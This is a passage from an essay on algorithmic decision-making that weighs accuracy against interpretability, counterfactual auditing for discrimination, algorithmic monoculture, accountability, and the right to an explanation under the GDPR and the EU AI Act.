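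Drugs and models differ in other ways. Nobody can offer a patient an equally effective version of lithium whose mechanism is known, but a hospital may be able to find a readable model as accurate as its opaque one. Defendants also can't refuse a risk score the way patients can refuse a drug, so courts can't simply adopt London's argument, which is about medicine. Most of the British jurors made a similar distinction when they chose accuracy for strokes and kidneys but not for offenders.

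London assumes that the most powerful methods gain accuracy by giving up access to what the model has learned. Grote and Buchholz reply in *Shaking up the dogma* that the choice between accuracy and access can often be settled on epistemic grounds, by asking which option gives people more true beliefs. Many philosophers think the choice depends instead on moral values, because a less accurate model harms some patients and an unreadable one prevents oversight.

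They say a real trade-off requires two conditions. It must be impossible to have both accuracy and interpretability, and the choice between them must be hard, with each option better in some important way. If either condition fails, there is no need to weigh moral values against each other. Three of their cases show how this can happen:

- **Predicting reoffending** fails the first condition, because a few readable rules are as accurate as COMPAS.
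- **Predicting protein structures** with AlphaFold, a neural network, fails the second. Scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them by experiment, so for now they should prefer the most accurate model.
- **Reading medical images** may fail the first condition if a network compares parts of a scan with stored examples. Such a network came close to the best accuracy on breast lesions, though Grote and Buchholz admit that this stretches the meaning of "interpretable".

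Grote and Buchholz also suggest that a slightly less accurate readable model can be the better choice if it helps doctors make more accurate decisions. Suppose an opaque model is right about 90% of scans and a readable one about 88%, but doctors who can follow the readable model catch more of its mistakes. If doctors reach 92% with the readable model and 91% with the opaque one, the hospital should choose the readable model on accuracy alone. Grote and Buchholz are cautious about this because there is little experimental evidence so far that people catch more mistakes when they can follow the model. They also point out that the participants in these experiments usually weren't experts and had never used the model before.

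Their approach removes some false dilemmas, but it can't remove every dilemma. If doctors with the opaque model still find one more cancer in every hundred, the hospital has to weigh that cancer against a patient's ability to question the result, which is a moral choice as well as a question of accuracy. Grote and Buchholz also assume a clearly specified purpose, but before anyone compares the models, somebody has to make the moral choice of whether a bail score should predict missed hearings, new arrests or violence. AlphaFold is an unusually easy case because scientists can check its predictions in a laboratory, whereas a court that jails a man can't find out whether he would have returned for his hearing.

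### Questioning a model with changed inputs

It is hard to prove that a person discriminated, because they can give a vague reason for their decision and may even believe it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argued that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. An investigator can give a model the same application twice, changing one fact the second time, and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work on a recruiter, who will remember the first application and may guess the purpose of the second.

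*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a score of 0.73 where the threshold is 0.80. If a rejected borrower corrects one entry and the score rises to 0.81, she can tell that the entry caused the rejection without understanding the model. Omar and colleagues tested language models on emergency cases in the same way.

This kind of test answers only some of the questions that a discrimination case raises. Others need much more access.

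| Question | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Would this applicant have passed with one fact changed? | The applicant's record and permission to run the version of the model that judged it |
| Does the model reject equally qualified people more often in one group? | Scores, group membership and later outcomes for many applicants |
| Is the model predicting the wrong thing? | The definition of the predicted outcome, the training data and a second measure of what matters |
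| Did the developer choose inputs in a way that harmed one group? | Records of the choices made and the means to retrain the model with different inputs |

Kleinberg and his coauthors recognized that the advantage depends on such access, and wanted the law to require organizations to keep the relevant data and records. ProPublica lacked this access in the dispute over COMPAS. It could count errors in each group but couldn't run the model on altered records, so it had to infer the role of race from the linear model that Rudin criticized.

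Even with full access, changing one fact at a time can miss discrimination. If a model doesn't use race, changing the race on an application will have no effect, even though the applicant's neighborhood may serve as a proxy for race. The hospital score that predicted costs would have passed this test, because the problem was the outcome it predicted. Changed records can also describe implausible people, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of work experience, for whom the model's output means little.

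People are easier to audit than the argument suggests. For example, researchers can send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical measure of unjustified disparities, intended or not, that works for both people and machines. Hiring decisions show such a disparity when they favor one group over similarly qualified people from another.

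Suppose two groups of 100 equally qualified people apply for a job, and the employer interviews only graduates of one university, who make up 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. An analyst who compares applicants from the same university will find no difference between the groups, while one who compares equally qualified applicants will find a gap of 40 percentage points in interview rates. Each analyst would get the same result whether a recruiter or a model applied the rule.

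Once somebody has found a problem with an algorithm, an agency can correct it and change every later decision, whereas appeal courts usually defer to the judges they review, as *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* notes. But a lawyer can question a human decision-maker under oath. *Beyond Explanation* warns that an algorithm gives no testimony, so the people it affects can't examine its reasoning unless they can test it. The paper proposes that licensed representatives run such tests for them in high-risk fields, without the company having to disclose its code.

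## The case for a stricter standard for machines

External tests can show that a model makes errors without showing why. Günther and Kasirzadeh think people should sometimes be able to demand that explanation from an algorithm, even though nobody could demand it from a person. They describe two kinds of situation in which an account of the main reasons is not enough, in reply to Zerilli and colleagues, who held that such an account is enough for both people and algorithms.

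### Faults in the design

One case that calls for a stricter standard of explanation is when the harm comes from how a system was built. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing all 189 people on board. An automatic stability system had pushed the nose down because the single sensor it relied on was reporting a false angle. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. An engineer who heard only this explanation would not learn that the system needed to check a second sensor.

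Günther and Kasirzadeh give two reasons for expecting this deeper explanation from machines but not from people. Engineers can usually describe how an algorithm is built, while nobody can trace a judge's ruling through her brain. Engineers are also responsible for an algorithm's design because they choose it and can change it. In a footnote, Günther and Kasirzadeh add a possible third reason, that people have a right to privacy and machines don't.

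Accident investigators also look beyond a pilot's reasons. They ask when she last slept, how the airline trained her and whether the cockpit layout misled her. A serious failure seems to call for a deeper explanation whether a person or a machine caused it, and investigators just find out more about machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh partly accept this. They say that if a neurological disorder makes a man swear at strangers, we explain his behavior by the disorder and not by his wishes. Their double standard then amounts to asking for more explanation where more is available, which is hard to object to. But it is also limited, because engineers could read the Boeing system, while investigators might learn very little from the design of a huge neural network. The crash is still a good argument for disclosing designs.

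### Models that have no reasons to report

In the other situation, an opaque model works properly but nobody can put its reasons into words. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 pixel values. One of its intermediate steps might multiply the seventh power of one pixel's value by the cube root of another's. No belief about dogs corresponds to that number. It could be true that the network would have answered differently if a certain pixel had been blue, but knowing this wouldn't help anyone predict its answer for the next picture. Dennett allows talk of beliefs only where it helps with prediction, so on his view we can't explain the network by its beliefs, as we would a person. A second program could approximate the network's reasons in ordinary words, but the approximation couldn't be checked because nobody can state the actual reasons.

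Zerilli and colleagues can reply that their example was an insurer, which uses inputs such as age and trips at night. Most disputed decisions about people use such inputs, and a driver can understand what would have changed her rate even if she can't understand the steps in between. An approximation can also be tested by checking whether it helps people predict the model's outputs.

Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we have to fall back on explaining the model's design, but for models that work with pictures, a description of the design would be full of the same meaningless quantities. For such models, their argument seems to support heavier testing, or keeping the model away from some decisions, more than disclosure. They call the stricter standard a default that other considerations can override, for example if it kept a powerful but opaque model from producing a breakthrough.

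### One model used everywhere

A faulty lending model can harm more people than a prejudiced loan officer because it can affect every applicant at every bank that uses it, not just the applicants one person handles. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated system to screen job candidates.

Creel and Hellman don't think an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs anyone. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is mostly harming her own company. A rejected applicant who complained would be claiming that she owes it to him to pursue her own interests efficiently, which would be a strange duty. Rejecting him for his race would wrong him, but for a different reason. Creel and Hellman are troubled by the same arbitrary rule operating across a whole sector, because it can take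 away most of a person's opportunities without justification. This can happen even if the model treats groups equally by every standard measure.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness, takes a stricter view of the manager, arguing that anyone who makes high-stakes decisions about people owes them a good reason out of respect, even if those people could try elsewhere.

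To see the effect of sharing a model, suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and every screening model wrongly rejects 20% of them. In the last column, the five models were trained on overlapping data, so all five reject the same 10% of applicants and make their other mistakes independently.

| | One shared model | Five models with unrelated errors | Five models with partly shared errors |
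|---|---|---|---|
| Average interviews per applicant | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rejected at least once | 2,000 | 6,723 | 5,006 |
| Rejected by all five | 2,000 | 3 | 1,000 |

The average applicant gets four interviews in every column, so checking each model's accuracy would show no difference between the columns. But five rejections out of five may keep a person out of work, while a single rejection does little harm. The last column matters because much of the problem would remain even if employers bought from five different companies, as Creel and Hellman also point out.

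Human recruiters don't necessarily belong in the middle column, though. If all five dislike the same accent, they will make some of the same errors too, and no single company can fix that with an update. Transparency doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Five employers who used the same four-line scorecard would all reject the same people, even though everyone could read the scorecard. Reading it would help an applicant correct a mistake in her record before applying again, but it wouldn't help someone the rule itself misjudged.

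Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for instance by adding randomness. If each employer interviewed a random tenth of the people the shared model rejected, the number of qualified applicants rejected by every employer would fall from 2,000 to about 1,180. The employers would also interview more unqualified people.

Employers, too, can lose from sharing a model, even one more accurate than their own staff. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in their 2021 work on what they call algorithmic monoculture. In an invented example, two employers each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. A recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, second 20% and last 30%. The software ranks her first 60% of the time, second 18% and last 22%. Each recruiter's mistakes are independent of the other's and of the software's, and a coin toss decides which employer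 chooses first. The table shows an employer's chance of hiring her.

| This employer uses | Other employer uses a recruiter | Other employer uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 40% | 37% |
| The software | 47% | 39% |

Each employer is better off using the software, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each has a 39% chance of hiring her, compared with 40% if both had kept their recruiters. A second recruiter may spot the applicant the first missed, but when both employers use the same program, the second just gets the program's next choice.

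### Who answers for the decision

People can question an official, blame her and remove her from her post. Software makes this harder, according to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, because nobody seems to have made the decision. The chapter describes an assessment program that asked whether a disabled person had any foot problems. The assessor answered no, because the person was an amputee. A caseworker free to use her judgment would have seen that this answer defeated the purpose of the question.

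In the public sector, several organizations often share responsibility. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, calls this a problem of "many hands," in which a government buys a system from a company, each makes some of the choices, and trade secrecy hides part of the work.

Responsibility is easier to assign for the decision to adopt an opaque model than for a particular refusal. Whoever signed the contract can be held responsible for it, and a welfare office can withdraw a model overnight, much faster than a judge can be removed. If a caseworker refuses a claim, her manager can ask her about it and decide whether to defend her. If an opaque model refuses it, the manager can say how well the model performed in tests but may be unable to say anything about this claimant's case.

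The usual remedy is to put a person in charge of each output, but this can fail in a way that accuracy figures don't show. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time on the task. Recruiters who have stopped thinking about the candidates are only nominally accountable for the result. Buijsman argues that explanations should help by making outputs easier to check, but he concedes that most explanation methods tested so far have improved decisions little or not at all.

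### Whether people have a right to an explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex proprietary model to identify weak teachers and used its scores to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Sarah Bax, who taught math there, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation.

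On this account, a right has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need some say in the rules that govern them, and they need to be able to plan their lives around those rules and contest mistakes. This matters most in institutions that hold power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

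People need different explanations for different purposes. A borrower who is planning ahead needs to know what generally gets people approved, while someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know the rule and why the institution thinks it is a good one. Without that knowledge, evidence may be useless to them. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for a series of low-skill jobs that used personality tests, and learned from a friend that he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a parent with legal training and wouldn't know what to make of the score.

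Explaining every decision in detail would be expensive, so Vredenburgh asks only for the general rules, along with free expert help in using them. Often the general rules are enough to reveal a fault. An Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits, for example, assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. If a man earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits, such a system would credit him with $1,000 every two weeks, including the weeks when he earned nothing, and send him a debt notice.

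This right applies to opaque bureaucracies as much as to algorithms, so it isn't a double standard. It also lets an institution decide with a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that approximate the model. I think that is its weak point, because if the rules and the model disagree about one borrower in ten, the institution will refuse some people who met every condition in the explanation.

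Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases. They consider explanations of single decisions, explanations of whole systems, and explanations grounded in the state's duty to justify itself to citizens. They argue that each is either unnecessary, impossible to get, or a worse way of securing what people really want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for other policies that rest on science. For example, a government may plan flood defenses with a model that hardly any resident could understand.

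The Australian case partly supports them, because an auditor who compared some debt notices with payslips would have found the fault without explaining any decisions. An audit of averages is much less likely to find a clerk's mistake in one man's file. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right to one. I doubt that individual errors are rare, given how easily typing mistakes get into a long form like the one for COMPAS. People could catch those errors just by seeing their data if the form were short, but with a long one they would want to know which entries mattered.

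Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) object that requiring explanations can make some decisions worse. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and others can check it. But in some decisions, people have to discover the criteria as they go. A publisher choosing a first novel may recognize a good one without being able to say beforehand what would make it good. If she had to choose by criteria that rejected authors could verify, she would probably choose worse books. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require a full one in particular cases. Their objection has less force for bail and welfare, where the law can fix the criteria in advance.

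### The best interpretable model as the rival

The arguments above are about whether machines should meet or exceed the standard set by human decision-makers. Rudin and colleagues think an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should instead be compared with the best interpretable model, and they want people to use the interpretable one "if possible".

Their answer about the robot surgeon makes this point, that the choice no longer matters once somebody builds an interpretable one. Their confidence that somebody can comes from networks that recognize images, and recognizing a bird is very different from removing a gallbladder. But they are right to ask whether an interpretable version is possible, because a hospital that has never looked for one doesn't know whether it needs the opaque machine.

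They also distrust the accuracy figures that make opaque models look necessary. They report that one model for choosing embryos in fertility treatment got an inflated AUROC because the test included many obvious cases. Suppose a model ranks a viable embryo above a plausible failure 65% of the time, and half the failures in the test are so obvious that it never gets them wrong. Its AUROC will be 0.825, although the clinic needs help only with the plausible ones. A test like this can inflate any model's score, including a readable one's, but doctors can at least check whether a readable model's reasoning makes sense.

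The idea of writing this comparison into law persists. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) reports a proposal by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril that legislators require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, since nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their head.

Such a law would have to define what counts as performing equally well. Suppose a court tests two models on 2,000 past cases and they disagree about 200 of them. Chance alone could then produce a gap of about 1.4 percentage points in accuracy, so the court couldn't confirm or rule out a true advantage of half a point. The choice of model would then depend on who had the burden of proof. The court would use the readable model if the seller had to show that its black box was better, but would keep the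 black box if defendants had to show that the two were equal. I would put the burden on the seller, who has the data and the money to run a larger test. The law would also need to require a serious search for a readable model, because a company could otherwise compare its black box with a readable model it had built badly.

### When no interpretable model is as good

Where the opaque model really is better, as it may be for many images and some tables, somebody has to decide whether its lead over the best interpretable model is worth the opacity. Organizations can also change what they use the opaque model for. Buijsman thinks they should avoid models whose output is practically the decision itself, and gives some examples of other roles:

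- **Sepsis.** A system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best tell them apart. The doctor then explains the diagnosis by the test results, without mentioning the system.
- **Insurance claims.** A model approves the claims it scores highly, and an employee examines all the others without seeing any AI advice. Every customer whose claim fails can get reasons from a person.

The insurance arrangement is clever because it automates only the decisions that nobody wants to appeal. It would be harder to use for bail. A model that released low-risk defendants and sent the rest to a judge would spare many people a hearing, but a victim might want to contest a release. The judge would also know that the model had not classed any of the defendants in front of her as low-risk, which amounts to a rough risk score. Even in insurance, a customer whom the model wrongly sends for review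 waits longer, and nobody can tell him why.

### What the law asks of machines and officials

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may still make them if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. Articles 13 to 15, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

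Smith notes that the two conditions, "solely" and "significant", keep these rights narrow. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid them by having a clerk approve every output. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have a particular decision explained. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in February 2025 in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, in a form that an ordinary person can understand. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to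 say how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

A company can meet this standard with an opaque model by rerunning it on altered data, so the ruling doesn't require interpretable models. The standard looks much like what Zerilli and colleagues wanted from their insurer. But the words "actually applied" should rule out a plausible explanation from a second program if that explanation doesn't match what the model did.

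Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of AI's role in certain decision procedures and of the main elements of the decision, including some decisions in which a person also took part. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, when the outcome significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The proposal did not change Article 86's date, but the right may be hard to use before those sections apply because it depends on a system being high-risk.

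*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that both laws reassure people without really helping them, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are too different. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, also see a gap between what a meaningful right would need and what machine learning can deliver. They trace the demand for explanations to the role giving reasons already plays in law.

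Human officials often have a duty to give reasons too. Vredenburgh cites two justifications from British administrative law. Reasons help other people predict how a public body will decide in future, and they help the person affected see whether there are grounds for an appeal. Neither justification requires officials to understand their own minds perfectly. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who says the law requires reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". If she is right, human opacity is a poor excuse for machine opacity, since it is part of why the law requires people to give reasons.

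The two duties differ somewhat. When an official refuses a permit, a court mostly considers whether her stated reasons are lawful and sensible, and seldom whether they are what really moved her. The ruling in C-203/22 is stricter because it requires a company to disclose the principles it actually applied, but it doesn't require the company to justify them. A phone company can comply by telling a customer that two late payments lowered his score, without showing that late payments are a good reason to refuse him a €10 contract.
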